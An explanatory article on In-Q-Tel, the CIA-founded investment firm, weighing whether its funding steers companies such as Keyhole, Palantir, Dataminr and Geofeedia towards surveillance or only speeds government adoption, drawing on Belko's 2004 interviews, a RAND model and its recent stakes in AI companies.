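# In-Q-Tel and the intelligence community's influence on commercial AI: the criticisms and the defences

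## What is In-Q-Tel, and what do its critics and defenders disagree about?

In-Q-Tel (IQT) is a nonprofit investment firm that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) founded in 1999 to bring commercial technology into American intelligence work. It is legally separate from the CIA, but government agencies fund it. IQT buys small stakes in young technology companies and often pays them to adapt their products for government users. It was an early investor in Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth. It now invests in fields including artificial intelligence, satellites and biotechnology.

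Critics say IQT pulls Silicon Valley, including AI companies, towards surveillance. Defenders say it only helps a slow government buy tools the market already makes. Both are claims about cause and effect, so it helps to know first what IQT does with a company.

### Why the CIA wanted an investor

During the Cold War the CIA often led in technology, and its own programmes produced the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites. By the late 1990s commercial computing had overtaken the agency. In *In-Q-Tel*, Yannuzzi (2000), a member of the CIA team that set up the firm, explains the reasoning behind it. Talent and capital had moved to companies that could offer shares and the prospect of a stock-market listing. The CIA had few links to those companies, and many of them knew little about what it needed.

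Purchasing rules made this worse. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most government contracts, imposes costs that small companies often refuse to bear. In *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*, German (2025) reports that Sue Gordon, the CIA officer who got IQT running, blamed a system designed around the big defence contractors. The CIA's staff and young software founders also differed in manner. In *In-Q-Tel*, a law-journal article critical of the scheme, Reinert (2013) quotes George Tenet, then the CIA's director, on how the founders saw his staff: "we were their fathers", stiff and in suits.

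Ruth David, the CIA's head of science and technology, proposed going outside the agency, and Tenet backed the idea. In 1998 a small team spent four months testing it on venture capitalists, executives and congressional staff. Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, then founded the corporation in February 1999, and its board hired Gilman Louie, a video-game entrepreneur, to run it. (Gordon insisted on the Q in the name, after the gadget-maker in the James Bond films.) The CIA wrote IQT's charter outside the usual purchasing rules so that the firm could sign deals without the agency's approval for each one.

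### How it differs from a venture capital firm

Venture capital is money for young companies that banks consider too risky to lend to. An ordinary venture capital firm raises a fund from pension funds and similar investors, buys large stakes in start-ups and usually takes a seat on each board. It hopes to sell its stakes some years later, through a stock-market listing or a takeover, for many times what it paid. About a third of the companies fail, so the successes have to cover the losses. The managers typically keep a fifth of the profits.

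IQT uses the same instruments for another purpose. In *IQT Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology*, a set of slides, IQT vice president Rubinson (2026) describes government agencies as IQT's "LPs", or limited partners, the usual term for the outside investors in a fund. Pension funds would expect the profits back, but IQT keeps its gains and can reinvest them. It takes small stakes and sits on boards as an observer, without control.

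IQT also measures success differently. Its chief executive, Steve Bowsher, told German that the goal is "pilots and adoptions", meaning trials by government users and then permanent use. Profit is welcome but secondary, though Rubinson points out that IQT can't ignore it altogether because it invests alongside firms that care about returns.

### One deal, step by step

When the CIA is the customer, a deal starts at an agency office called the In-Q-Tel Interface Center (QIC). According to the CIA's early description, QIC works with technical staff and managers to list critical problems each year. It gives IQT these problems in unclassified form. The founders also ruled out work that the government would later classify, because partner companies would lose the chance to sell the result.

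IQT then looks for companies, both by cold-calling them and by reading the business plans it receives. Aerospace America's *Not-for-Profit Serves as Strategic Investor to Bridge Government Capability Gaps* (2026) reports a talk by Jenny Irvine, another IQT vice president, who said the firm reviews nearly 1,000 companies a year and invests in around 80. The vetting covers finances, security and engineering, and it can be gruelling. One chief executive told a researcher in 2004 that a group of PhDs had sat in the office for two or three months. IQT makes the final choice, though according to Reinert it considers QIC's view first.

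Once the deal is signed, the company may start a work program, the part of the deal that pays it to adapt its product. In Reinert's example, the CIA needs a communications antenna half the size of the existing one, and IQT could help pay to shrink it. Under the original charter, the company could keep ownership of what it developed, and the government got a permanent licence to use it. The company could therefore include a feature built for an agency in the version it sold to everyone else.

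The next stage is a trial. Altaeros, which IQT backed, makes a communications antenna carried by a self-flying blimp. At the demonstration flight, the blimp tore apart in front of its prospective government customer. Yan Zheng, IQT's chief of staff, told German that the customer's staff suggested buying stronger fabric from one of the military's suppliers. Altaeros did, and the design worked.

An agency does not have to buy a product after a successful trial. If it wants to, it must find the money and sign its own contract with the vendor. Yannuzzi expected this step to be the hardest, and wrote that the venture would count as a failure if the CIA's line managers did not take up the products. Irvine put the pilot rate at about 70% and the adoption rate at about 50%. Those figures are high for such young companies, but they come from IQT itself, and they include any agencies that would have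 bought the products without its help.

### Where the money goes

Reinert writes that IQT deals reported in the 2000s were usually worth $500,000 to $3 million, with 15 to 20% going into shares and the rest into licences and work programs. A $2 million deal would therefore have bought $300,000 to $400,000 of shares. The percentages are rough because they come from a 2005 newspaper report and an IQT vice president quoted in a 2008 book. Still, on these figures IQT looks more like a customer commissioning features than an ordinary shareholder.

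In-Q-Tel's *Who We Are*, an older web page, describes an investment as a work program plus a stake, usually a warrant (a right to buy shares later at a set price). In-Q-Tel's *our history*, on its current website, gives a slightly different account that separates two kinds of deal. Rubinson makes the same distinction but gives a higher upper limit.

| Deal | Size | Split between shares and development |
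| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical deal, 2000s (Reinert) | $500,000 to $3 million | 15–20% shares, the rest licences and work |
| Technology development agreement, 2026 | $500,000 to $3 million (In-Q-Tel); up to $5 million (Rubinson) | Includes a small stake; no split given |
| Equity-only investment, 2026 | $250,000 to $500,000 | All shares |

So the 15 to 20% figure should be used only for the 2000s. The equity-only deals matter to the argument because they don't pay for any product changes. IQT describes them as a way to see new technology and a possible route to later work. The claim that IQT pays companies to redesign products can apply only to the development agreements, and the firm's headline count of investments doesn't separate these from the equity-only deals.

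### How big it is

That count stood at more than 850 on 23 April 2026, with about 15% of the investments in companies based outside the United States. The Washington Times (2025) reported the 800th investment in April 2025 and noted that IQT had announced passing 325 eight years earlier.

IQT's budget in its first year was about $28 million. German puts its public funding now at around $100 million a year and its assets at roughly $1 billion, and estimates from tax filings that it has invested a total of at least $1.8 billion. IQT would not discuss the number. Spread over 800 investments, $1.8 billion comes to $2.25 million each, which fits the deal sizes above. The total is small by industry standards. Andreessen Horowitz, a single Silicon Valley firm, had raised $2.7 billion within about three years of its founding in 2009. If IQT has a large effect on commercial technology, the amount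 it invests is unlikely to be the reason.

The founders hoped that investment gains would eventually reduce IQT's reliance on the CIA. Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001) reports that an independent panel suggested that year judging the firm by its progress towards supporting itself and by how much it sped up the CIA's adoption of new technology. A quarter-century later, the public subsidy is several times larger than at the start.

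IQT has also gained customers since 1999, when the CIA was the only one. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images, joined in 2001, the FBI in 2004 and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, in 2009. The Army and Navy followed in 2025. The latest addition is the Department of War. Under an October 2026 agreement, reported in Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026), IQT will scout and assess technology for the department in six areas, including applied AI. The department wants prototypes in field evaluations within 12 months. Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026) reports that Bowsher had already announced a shift towards fewer, larger investments in areas such as autonomy and contested logistics (moving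 supplies under attack).

### The two claims

Critics argue that IQT causes companies to build more for surveillance and intelligence than they otherwise would (the steering claim). Defenders argue that IQT leaves commercial technology largely unchanged and only gets it into government use sooner (the adoption claim).

Both claims compare what happened with what would have happened without IQT, which nobody can observe. A company that takes IQT's money and then sells to the CIA fits both equally well. To tell which claim is right, we would need to know whether the product, or the company's plans for it, would have been different without IQT.

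The founding plan, as Yannuzzi describes it, allowed for both. IQT would first test existing products against the CIA's needs, and the agency could buy any that passed directly from the vendor, which is almost exactly what the adoption claim describes. Where no existing product met the need, IQT would pay for research, aiming at gaps where other investment was "small or nonexistent". Yannuzzi also offered the CIA's hard problems to companies as possible "market drivers", which is close to what the critics fear.

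Two companies that German interviewed describe different degrees of influence by IQT. Bounce Imaging makes a camera-covered ball that police or soldiers throw into a room before entering. It was already testing the ball with about 100 police agencies when IQT invested in 2018. The military then became a customer, and the chief executive says annual sales have gone from about $1 million to a projected $15 million. The basic idea predated IQT's investment, and what changed was mostly the buyer. The second company makes the Molar Mic, a communicator worn on a back tooth, and its chief executive says there is "no way" the device would exist without IQT. This is the kind of causation the steering claim needs, although the Molar Mic is not a surveillance tool. Both accounts come from grateful recipients of IQT's support, who have no reason to play down its part.

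The Molar Mic is also a problem for the defenders. Gordon complains that journalists never write about "what exists because of" IQT. That is a fair defence of IQT's value, but it contradicts the claim that IQT only speeds up purchases of things that would exist anyway. Even if the adoption claim is true, people who think intelligence agencies should not have a given tool will still object to their getting it sooner, whoever designed it.

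The adoption claim also depends on the government remaining slow to buy technology. Bennet (2026) reports in *CIA Director John Ratcliffe Reports on Milestones in Tech Procurement Reform* that the CIA is trying to cut its own buying process to six months to get AI and other technology faster. If it succeeds, IQT will have less delay to remove.

### Four routes of influence

Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, who chairs the European Parliament's security and defence committee, argues that IQT can exert strategic influence through its stakes, observer rights, development and licence deals, and access to government contracts (O'Donnell and Rugamer, 2026, *CIA-backed investor helped top German drones firm break into US*). IQT can influence a company in four ways: by choosing whether to fund it, paying for changes, introducing it to buyers, and signalling its quality to other investors.

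IQT's choice of companies matters most where nobody else would invest. Zheng says IQT is content with a company whose market is too small to multiply an investor's money, as long as the government gets a product. IQT's decision may determine whether such a product exists, but it probably makes very little difference to a company that venture firms are already competing to fund.

Paying for changes is the most direct route to influence, since the work program specifies what the company's engineers are to do. IQT maintains that the changes also improve the commercial product, and its *Our Mission* describes adapting technologies to serve both markets. That may often be true, but engineers' time is limited, and an agency's request can displace something that other customers wanted.

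IQT's introductions can matter more to a company than its money. Sven Kruck, co-chief executive of the German drone maker Quantum Systems, told O'Donnell and Rugamer that American investors including IQT helped it win work with the CIA and the FBI. The intelligence work was modest, but it gave the company credibility. Kruck also said that IQT had not sent a "proactive email" in two years, which suggests little close direction. Introductions can still influence a company without such direction, because a company that has found a rich new customer may redesign its product for that customer without being asked.

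IQT's backing is a signal to other investors because it vets the companies. Paul Kwan of the venture firm General Catalyst, which has co-invested with IQT several times, called the vetting a "giant proctology exam" that was worth it for the stamp of approval. Private investment that follows this approval could extend IQT's influence well beyond its own budget. But IQT also likes to invest alongside venture firms, and where those firms had already picked the company, its approval attracted no extra money.

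## Has In-Q-Tel pushed commercial technology toward surveillance?

Critics of IQT mostly base their arguments on particular companies. Almost every account mentions Keyhole and Palantir, usually as proof that the CIA was involved in products the public now knows. The two companies were doing very different things before IQT invested, and their histories support different conclusions.

### Keyhole

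Keyhole sold a three-dimensional model of the Earth, built from satellite and aerial photographs, that users could fly through on an ordinary PC. Keyhole said it started in 2001 with money from Sony. Its news page shows that it was offering the viewer over the internet by September 2002 and agreed in January 2003 to combine its images with a property-data firm's records. IQT invested the following month.

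In-Q-Tel was acting for the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, since renamed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. That June, In-Q-Tel (2003) announced that the agency had begun using Keyhole's software in the Pentagon within two weeks, in support of troops in Iraq, which left little time to redesign it. The announcement mentions work to make the system handle government map data, and Institutional Investor's *The Intelligence Investor* also mentions a secure server for the agency. Keyhole was also selling to television networks, insurers and real estate firms. It released a consumer version in November 2003, and Google bought the company in 2004.

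German describes Keyhole in 2003 as looking to build a tool for the mapping agency, but these dates show that the company already had a product and a civilian market. Keyhole's product therefore fits the adoption claim well. Critics have a better argument about the company's survival. Institutional Investor calls IQT's money, about $2 million, "last-minute financing", and if Keyhole was about to run out of cash, Google Earth may owe its existence partly to the CIA. Even so, IQT kept alive a mapping tool that estate agents also wanted.

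The same article describes a lesser-known company whose history is closer to what critics fear. Systems Research and Development, in Las Vegas, sold casinos and retailers a program called NORA, which compared names, addresses and phone records to find dishonest employees. IQT invested in 2001. The company then worked on Terrorism Information Awareness, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to search huge stores of personal data for terrorists. Congress stopped funding the project in 2003 over privacy concerns. So a commercial product moved into government surveillance research after IQT invested, although the article doesn't say that IQT arranged the work. The software also needed little change, since it already looked for suspicious links between people.

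Gilman Louie, then IQT's chief executive, told the magazine that IQT wanted "a seat at the table" when companies made strategic decisions. He scoffed at the suggestion that the CIA might hide "trapdoors" in commercial software, arguing that discovery would ruin the companies IQT was trying to help. That is a good reason to doubt the trapdoor theory, but it doesn't address the claim that IQT steers companies, which would require only an influential adviser with a customer in mind.

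### Palantir

Palantir had no civilian product for IQT to divert. Washingtonian's *Killer App* (2012) traces the idea for its software to PayPal, the online payments company that Peter Thiel co-founded. PayPal's fraud software let human investigators search transactions and map the connections between suspects, and after the 11 September 2001 attacks Thiel and his four Palantir co-founders wanted to hunt terrorists the same way. A Palantir document describes the platform as designed for intelligence analysts "from its inception". In its description of itself for its 2020 stock-market listing, reproduced by Renaissance Capital, Palantir also says it began with intelligence work and took on commercial clients later.

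IQT improved Palantir's chance of succeeding and changed much of the detail of its software. Several venture capital firms had turned Palantir down, and one investor suggested IQT just after rejecting the company. Two of the founders spent eight weeks writing a version of the software to show Louie. IQT then invested about $2 million, roughly 5% of the nearly $40 million that Palantir's investors spent before the company earned anything.

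The meetings that came with IQT's money mattered more than the money itself. A Wall Street Journal report, reposted as The Velvet Rocket's *Peter Thiel's Golden Touch* (2009), says IQT arranged for Palantir's engineers to meet intelligence analysts. The engineers flew back to Washington every other week for about two years, each time with a version revised to the analysts' requests. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told Washingtonian that he and a colleague had more than 300 such meetings. The founders learned from these meetings that analysts wanted to search other agencies' data as well as their own, but that each agency had to be able to restrict who saw what. Palantir therefore built a system that checked every item against the user's security clearance and recorded what each user read. This is unusually good evidence that an intelligence customer shaped a product, and the records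 also make misuse easier to trace.

The CIA let Palantir test its software on classified data in the agency's counterterrorism centre, but the company still had no contract in mid-2008. By 2012 its customers included the CIA, the FBI, the Marine Corps and the police in New York and Los Angeles. After Palantir helped track down members of a Mexican drug cartel, federal officials bought licences for 1,150 investigators and analysts, at $7.5 million a year. The board overseeing federal stimulus spending used the same software to look for fraud. The Intercept's *How Peter Thiel's Palantir Helped the NSA Spy on the Whole World* (2017) ties the company to mass surveillance abroad.

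Palantir's founders chose to build software for intelligence work themselves, but IQT probably made the software better suited to that work and brought it into use sooner. Truthdig's *How the Government Outsourced Intelligence to Silicon Valley*, an extract from a 2015 book, says the referral to IQT "rescued" a company with no customers and no investor except Thiel. Thiel was a billionaire and could have replaced the $2 million, but the access would have been harder to replace. Palantir did have other ways to get access. Richard Perle, a former chair of the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board, introduced the founders to John Poindexter, who had run DARPA's terrorism-data project, and Karp says that many of the experts they consulted also helped them gain access.

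IQT's early backing did not guarantee Palantir good relations with the agencies. Alden (2017), in *Palantir's Relationship With America's Spies Has Been Worse Than You'd Think*, reported that by summer 2015 Karp was telling staff that the CIA was "recalcitrant". The NSA had stopped working with the company. By 2019, according to SecurityWeek, slightly more than half of Palantir's revenue came from outside government. Software shaped by spies had found a large commercial market. Critics usually describe commercial technology being diverted toward surveillance, but people worried about surveillance may find movement in the other direction no more comforting.

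### The 2016 list

In April 2016 The Intercept published an IQT document that named 38 companies whose IQT funding had not been public. Four of them monitored social media:

| Company | What it sold | Reported users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataminr | Alerts drawn from the full stream of public tweets | Hedge funds, news outlets, police |
| Geofeedia | Search and monitoring of posts by location | Dozens of police forces, Mall of America, McDonald's |
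| PATHAR | Maps of who associates with whom, and signs of "radicalization" | The FBI |
| TransVoyant | Predictions from tweets, satellites, radar and other data | The US military in Afghanistan |

Geofeedia caused the most alarm. It promoted its research on Greenpeace activists, student demonstrators and minimum-wage campaigners, and offered to track protests for police and companies. One of its executives said it could predict violence at Black Lives Matter protests from the location and mood of tweets, by giving phrases positive or negative points. Lee Rowland, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), objected that private companies were deciding which algorithms marked somebody as a threat. She warned that such scores could single people out for their opinions, race or religion, and that governments were building dossiers from constitutionally protected speech.

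IQT also did this kind of research itself, at a Silicon Valley laboratory called Lab41. In February 2016, Lab41 published an article on predicting a Twitter user's location from the locations of the user's friends. Another project tested whether neural networks could classify a tweet as positive, negative or neutral towards a given topic. A member of IQT's technical staff wrote in 2012 that agencies increasingly needed to monitor social media to follow "erupting political movements", epidemics and disasters. This evidence rules out the possibility that IQT simply came across four firms by chance in a fashionable field, but it does not establish that IQT altered a company's product.

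The same document also supports a more ordinary reading. *These Hot Tech Companies Are in the CIA's Secret Investment Portfolio* (Zarya, 2016) presented it as a list of Silicon Valley's most sought-after start-ups. Those four companies make up about 11% of the 38. The others include Docker and Databricks, whose software helps businesses run programs and process data, and it would be hard to argue that IQT turned Docker towards spying. The list also includes Rocket Lab, which launches small satellites, and Voltaiq, which analyses batteries.

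But 11% is too low if surveillance means more than reading tweets. Orbital Insight analysed satellite images, Spaceflight Industries supplied them, and Echodyne made radar. Interset looked for "insider threats" among an organisation's own staff, and TRX Systems located people and equipment indoors. Adding these five brings the total to nine, or nearly a quarter of the list. All five also had ordinary uses. The World Bank, for example, used Orbital Insight to track poverty. The list covers only investments that IQT had kept quiet. IQT had publicly backed other firms that scanned online data, including Visible Technologies, NetBase and Recorded Future, so neither percentage represents its whole portfolio.

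The Intercept does not report when IQT invested in the four monitoring firms or what each was building beforehand, which weakens the list as evidence for the steering claim more than its percentages do. Three former Yale roommates, not the CIA, started one of them, Dataminr, in 2009, and investors valued it at $700 million by early 2015. The list shows what IQT was looking for, but not whether these companies would have done anything different without IQT.

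### Twitter and Facebook withdraw their data

Within six months, two of the four firms had lost something they needed, and in both cases a social media company took it away.

Dataminr depended on Twitter, which owned about 5% of the company and allowed only Dataminr to both read the entire stream of public tweets and sell the results. *Twitter Bars Intelligence Agencies From Using Analytics Service* (Stewart and Maremont, 2016), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that American intelligence agencies had gained access to Dataminr after IQT invested. When a pilot arranged by IQT ended, Twitter told Dataminr it did not want the relationship with the agencies to continue. This account came from an unnamed person familiar with the matter, though a senior intelligence official confirmed that Twitter had cut the agencies off and thought it was worried about the "optics" of looking close to spies.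 Twitter told Mount, for *Twitter Has Cut Off Real-Time Alerts to U.S. Spy Agencies* (2016), that it had "never authorized" the sale of its data to governments for surveillance. It would not tell the Journal how Dataminr had managed to serve the government for two years.

CIA director John Brennan soon publicly supported the main point of the Journal's report. Wieczner (2016), in *CIA Director Is 'Disappointed' in Twitter and Dataminr*, reported that he told a Senate committee in June that Dataminr appeared to have been "directed to not provide its service" to the agency. Brennan also complained about the lack of cooperation from private companies.

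Twitter later influenced the product too. Twitter (2016) wrote in a letter to the ACLU that December that it had worked with Dataminr during the year to limit the version sold to public bodies to breaking-news alerts. Dataminr also cut off fusion centres, the offices where federal, state and local agencies pool intelligence. Dataminr said in a statement included with the letter that its government customers could not search old tweets, profile users or analyse posts by location. It didn't say which of these they had been able to do before. This is better evidence of one company influencing another's product than anything published about IQT's dealings with Dataminr, and Twitter's influence was away from surveillance.

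The ACLU of California requested public records from 63 law enforcement agencies in the state and found emails in which Geofeedia advertised special access to data from Twitter, Facebook and Instagram. Cagle (2016), in *Facebook, Instagram, and Twitter Provided Data Access for a Surveillance Product*, wrote that police had used Geofeedia to monitor protests in Oakland and Baltimore. Fortune's *Police Used Facebook, Twitter Data to Track Protesters* (2016), a Reuters report, describes Geofeedia marketing in which a Baltimore detective said police had intercepted children carrying backpacks full of rocks after the company passed on chatter from a local high school. The posts were public, but the ACLU of California (2016) told Facebook that such data deals enabled "dangerous police surveillance" and chilled free speech.

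Facebook and Instagram ended Geofeedia's access on 19 September 2016. Twitter had added contract terms against surveillance in February and later sent a cease-and-desist letter, but it did not suspend Geofeedia until 11 October, the day the ACLU published its findings.

These episodes show a limit on IQT's influence. It could introduce Dataminr to the agencies, but it could not make Twitter keep supplying the tweets, and Twitter cared more about its reputation than about disappointing the CIA. But this limit applies only where a company depends on someone else's data. Palantir's software ran on databases the agencies already held, so no outside supplier could cut off its data. The platforms were also slow to act. The agencies had already used Dataminr for about two years, and Geofeedia claimed more than 500 law enforcement and public safety clients by the time it lost its feeds.

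### Did intelligence money shape Google?

The critics' most ambitious argument concerns Google. In *How the CIA Made Google* (2015), the journalist Nafeez Ahmed argued that American intelligence agencies had nurtured the company from the beginning. Jeff Nesbit, a former official at the National Science Foundation, made a narrower argument in Quartz in 2017 about CIA and NSA research grants. Yasha Levine's *Surveillance Valley* (2018) placed Google in a military history of the internet going back to the 1960s.

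IQT cannot be responsible for Google's origins, because Google was founded in 1998, a year before IQT. The argument about Google's early years concerns university research money. Sergey Brin and Larry Page developed their search engine as graduate students at Stanford, and their 1998 paper on it credits a National Science Foundation project that DARPA and NASA also helped to fund. Ahmed and Nesbit also point to Massive Digital Data Systems, a programme through which the CIA and NSA supported research on handling very large data collections. Ahmed cites a former manager of that programme who said it had paid for part of Brin's work.

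If so, the agencies helped to fund research that they expected to find useful. That is much less than creating a company, and Nesbit himself rejected the idea that the CIA had directly funded Google's creation. Governments pay for a great deal of computer science, and Brin and Page's method of ranking web pages by the links between them was just as useful for everyday searches. Unlike an IQT deal, a research grant also comes without shares, a board observer or a work program.

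Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) offers a more plausible account of how Google came to collect so much about its users. Zuboff traces the practice to advertising. After the dot-com crash, Google needed revenue and found that it could use records of people's behaviour to predict what they would click. The September 11 attacks then made the government less inclined to restrict such collection, since its own agencies wanted the results. On this account, the intelligence agencies protected a form of commercial surveillance they had not designed, which is a serious charge against the government but gives IQT a very small role.

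IQT's clearest link with Google is Google's purchase of Keyhole, six years after Google's founding. In *F-2015-01753 Appeal*, a requester challenged the CIA's refusal to release any correspondence with Google about Keyhole. The agency had cited exemptions for classified material and for information protected by other laws. The correspondence might show a closer relationship than the public record does, but the refusal alone doesn't show one, because the CIA withholds many records.

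More recent criticism extends beyond IQT. *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (González, 2024), written for Brown University's Costs of War project, describes a military economy that is expanding rapidly from Washington into Silicon Valley. Much of that expansion comes through ordinary contracts. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud-computing contracts with a shared ceiling of $9 billion, five times German's estimate of IQT's total investment to date. Contracts of that size would give large technology companies a reason to build for the military even if IQT did not exist. IQT is more likely to influence small companies, for which a $2 million deal and an introduction to the right analysts can determine what the engineers work on next.

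## Does its money change what companies build, AI companies included?

IQT's leaders describe the firm as a go-between. Zheng told German that government buyers who hear from both "two guys in a garage" and Raytheon turn the two guys away, and that IQT is "the translator" that gets small companies heard. Bowsher told Axios that he supports the Trump administration's aim to "get tech on-mission faster".

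The companies that IQT's supporters cite show faster adoption, but also some influence on design. Bounce Imaging expected to have nearly 1,000 of its throwable cameras in the Defense Department by the end of 2025, and says Special Operations Command relies on them. It had designed the camera before IQT invested, but its engineers now have to satisfy soldiers as well as police officers. The agency that wanted Altaeros's blimp was already spending millions of dollars on a less capable system, so IQT helped it move towards a better one. The agency's staff also told Altaeros where to find stronger fabric. The maker of the Molar Mic credits IQT with the device's existence, and now sells to customers it isn't allowed to name.

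A.J. Bertone, who runs IQT's West Coast team, said its staff help "align the different technology and engineering decisions" of companies and agencies. Suppliers and customers do this all the time, and it often improves the product. It still influences what companies build, though a handful of success stories can't show how often IQT changes a product or by how much.

### What 13 companies said

For *Government Venture Capital*, a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Belko (2004) telephoned executives at 13 companies in IQT's portfolio and asked each 12 questions. Some were about the companies' dealings with the government before IQT invested, and others were about what IQT had contributed. One was whether the relationship had affected how the company "developed or marketed its product offerings".

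Four of the 13 companies had not seriously pursued government customers before In-Q-Tel came along. Another four wanted government customers but had sold them little or nothing, or worried about the terms, especially the risk of losing control of their intellectual property. The other five had few such worries and were already pursuing government work. Belko concluded that In-Q-Tel had created relationships with the intelligence community that would not otherwise have existed.

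That is easiest to believe of the business the thesis calls Company 3, which was far from Washington, had decided to sell only to commercial customers, and was within weeks of closing when IQT got back in touch after a year. The conclusion is less certain for some of the others. Company 4 had no government contract before IQT but thought one "would have been inevitable". The head of Company 5, one of the four that had not pursued the government, thought the agencies might have sought its technology anyway after the September 11 attacks.

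For many of the companies Belko asked, IQT's main effect was on whom they could sell to. When asked what IQT had contributed, ten companies mentioned introductions and access to customers, nine mentioned the credibility that came from passing IQT's vetting, and nine mentioned money. Only four mentioned help with developing their technology. Company 4 said it would have accepted as little as $75,000 to have IQT on its side.

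Belko didn't tabulate the answers to the question about products, but individual interviews give some idea of what changed:

- Company 1 reported no "directional changes". IQT's requests fitted its existing plans but altered the order in which it built some features. A few requests were too unusual to be of interest to its other customers.
- Company 3 twice worked with IQT on detailed specifications for the next version of its software. It also set up a group to sell to the government. Its co-founder thought the effect on its choice of markets was strategic and the effect on the product more "tactical".
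- Company 4 said that everything it built with IQT's money became part of its standard product.

Companies 9 and 11, by contrast, each already had an intelligence agency as a customer. The agency wanted changes to the product and sent the company to IQT, which could pay for them. In these two cases the money was plainly meant to change a product, but the agency had wanted the changes before IQT became involved and might have found another way to pay for them.

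All this comes from people with reason to be kind to IQT. IQT supplied their contact details, and Belko warned that they might have held back in case their comments reached IQT. The sample also leaves out three companies that had gone out of business and left the portfolio, because Belko approached only the 21 that IQT listed publicly. Most importantly, the study had no comparison group of similar companies without IQT's backing. Twelve of the 13 executives said their company's outlook had improved since IQT invested, but we can't tell how many would have said the same after taking money from another investor.

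### RAND's model

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, studied the incentives mathematically in *Venture Capital and Strategic Investment for Developing Government Mission Capabilities* (2014). The Pentagon's office for countering roadside bombs had asked how government-backed investors get private companies to adapt their inventions.

The model has two players, a government investor and a company. The investor moves first, giving the company a share *d* of a fixed budget for general research and reserving the rest for developing prototypes for the government. In an equity-only deal, *d* is 1.

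Each dollar the company then spends on research has a fixed chance, *λ*, of producing a usable idea. A proportion of the ideas, *γ*, naturally suit government buyers, and the rest suit private ones. The company decides which market to build each idea's prototype for. Building for the market the idea naturally suits costs nothing extra, but turning it towards the other market, which RAND calls rechannelling, costs *c*. The company can offer any finished prototype to both markets, but buyers are more likely to want one made for their own market.

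The company wants to sell as much as possible. The investor gets a share of those sales and also places extra value on sales to the government. What they do depends on how "picky" the two kinds of buyer are, meaning how much a buyer's chance of buying rises when the prototype is made for it. If private buyers are the pickier ones, the investor should reserve nothing. If the government is somewhat pickier, the investor should reserve just enough to rechannel every idea that suits private buyers. The best share for general research is then:

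*d* = 1 / (1 + (1 − *γ*)*λc*)

This assumes that the investor cares enough about government sales and that rechannelling isn't too expensive.

Suppose the budget is $100, half of all ideas suit the government, every $2 of research produces one idea, and rechannelling an idea costs $1. The formula gives *d* = 0.8, so the investor reserves $20. Suppose also that a prototype made for the government has a 60% chance of selling to the government and a 30% chance of selling privately. A prototype made for private buyers has a 50% chance of selling privately and a 10% chance of selling to the government. These numbers are only an illustration, but they produce the following results:

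| | Nothing reserved | $20 reserved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spent on research | $100 | $80 |
| Ideas produced | 50 | 40 |
| Government prototypes | 25 | 40 |
| Private-market prototypes | 25 | 0 |
| Expected government sales | 17.5 | 24 |
| Expected private sales | 20 | 12 |

In this small illustration of the steering claim, the reserved money produces 15 more government prototypes and eliminates the private ones. It also leaves the company with ten fewer ideas, because money spent on rechannelling can't go to research. The company would not have chosen this by itself, since its total expected sales fall from 37.5 to 36. But once the investor has restricted $20 to government prototypes, the company does better by using the money than by leaving it idle.

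Without the reserved money, the company goes back to 25 prototypes of each kind, but only because the government in this example is moderately picky. If the government's chance of buying a prototype made for it were 80% instead of 60%, the prospect of sales would be enough for the company to rechannel every idea using its general funds, without a subsidy. A company that turns towards intelligence work after meeting IQT may therefore be responding to the customer, and IQT's development money may have made no difference.

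The model exaggerates how sharply companies switch because, as RAND acknowledges, its simple linear equations produce all-or-nothing results. It also includes only one company with one source of money. RAND did not measure how picky the intelligence agencies are, and it says in the preface that its research could not determine whether IQT met its objective. The model shows how IQT could steer a company, but it isn't evidence that IQT has done so.

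RAND's account of how IQT works, based on published sources and interviews, is closer to direct evidence. It says a work program sometimes adapts features a company had already planned, and at other times gives the company a reason to introduce features sooner or to add new ones that may also appeal to commercial customers. That matches what executives told Belko. IQT's money can change a product, but many of the changes are to timing and detail.

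### Does IQT attract $40 for every dollar it invests?

According to German, IQT has said that commercial investors usually put in about $40 for every dollar it invests. Belko reports a lower estimate from 2002, when IQT said other investors had contributed between 2 and 20 times as much as it had, or $300 million altogether.

The ratio of other investors' money to IQT's can't show that IQT attracted that money. If IQT puts $500,000 into a round of $20.5 million, the ratio is 40 to 1, even if every other investor had committed before IQT got involved. Joining larger rounds or investing less in each would raise the ratio even if IQT persuaded nobody to invest.

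Some companies say IQT helped them raise money. Company 6 told Belko that IQT's backing made other venture investors more willing to take a meeting and believe the company's claims. Company 12 was in talks with a leading venture firm it had met through an IQT conference. Company 1, however, tried several times to interest IQT and failed until Kleiner Perkins, a well-known venture firm, invested. Its executive thought Kleiner's backing got IQT's attention. RAND also notes that when IQT buys shares, it typically accepts the terms private investors have negotiated, which suggests that it often joins deals others have already shaped.

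Government money may replace private money. RAND says this worry was one reason the George W. Bush administration stopped funding government-run venture funds, though it continued to fund IQT. One of the funds it dropped, at NASA, closed in 2007 after a single investment.

A high ratio is a problem for critics too. A company that has raised $40 from commercial investors for every dollar from IQT has investors who want the largest possible market, and few of them will want its engineers to spend a year on a feature that only the CIA will buy. The ratio would support the steering claim only if IQT had drawn in those investors and they shared its priorities.

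### AI companies

IQT has joined several large AI funding rounds since late 2025. Lila Sciences, which is building laboratories where AI helps design and run experiments, extended an earlier round by $115 million in October 2025. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that develops AI models, raised about $135 million that November. Deepgram, whose software transcribes and generates speech, raised $130 million in January 2026. Investors valued each company at more than $1 billion.

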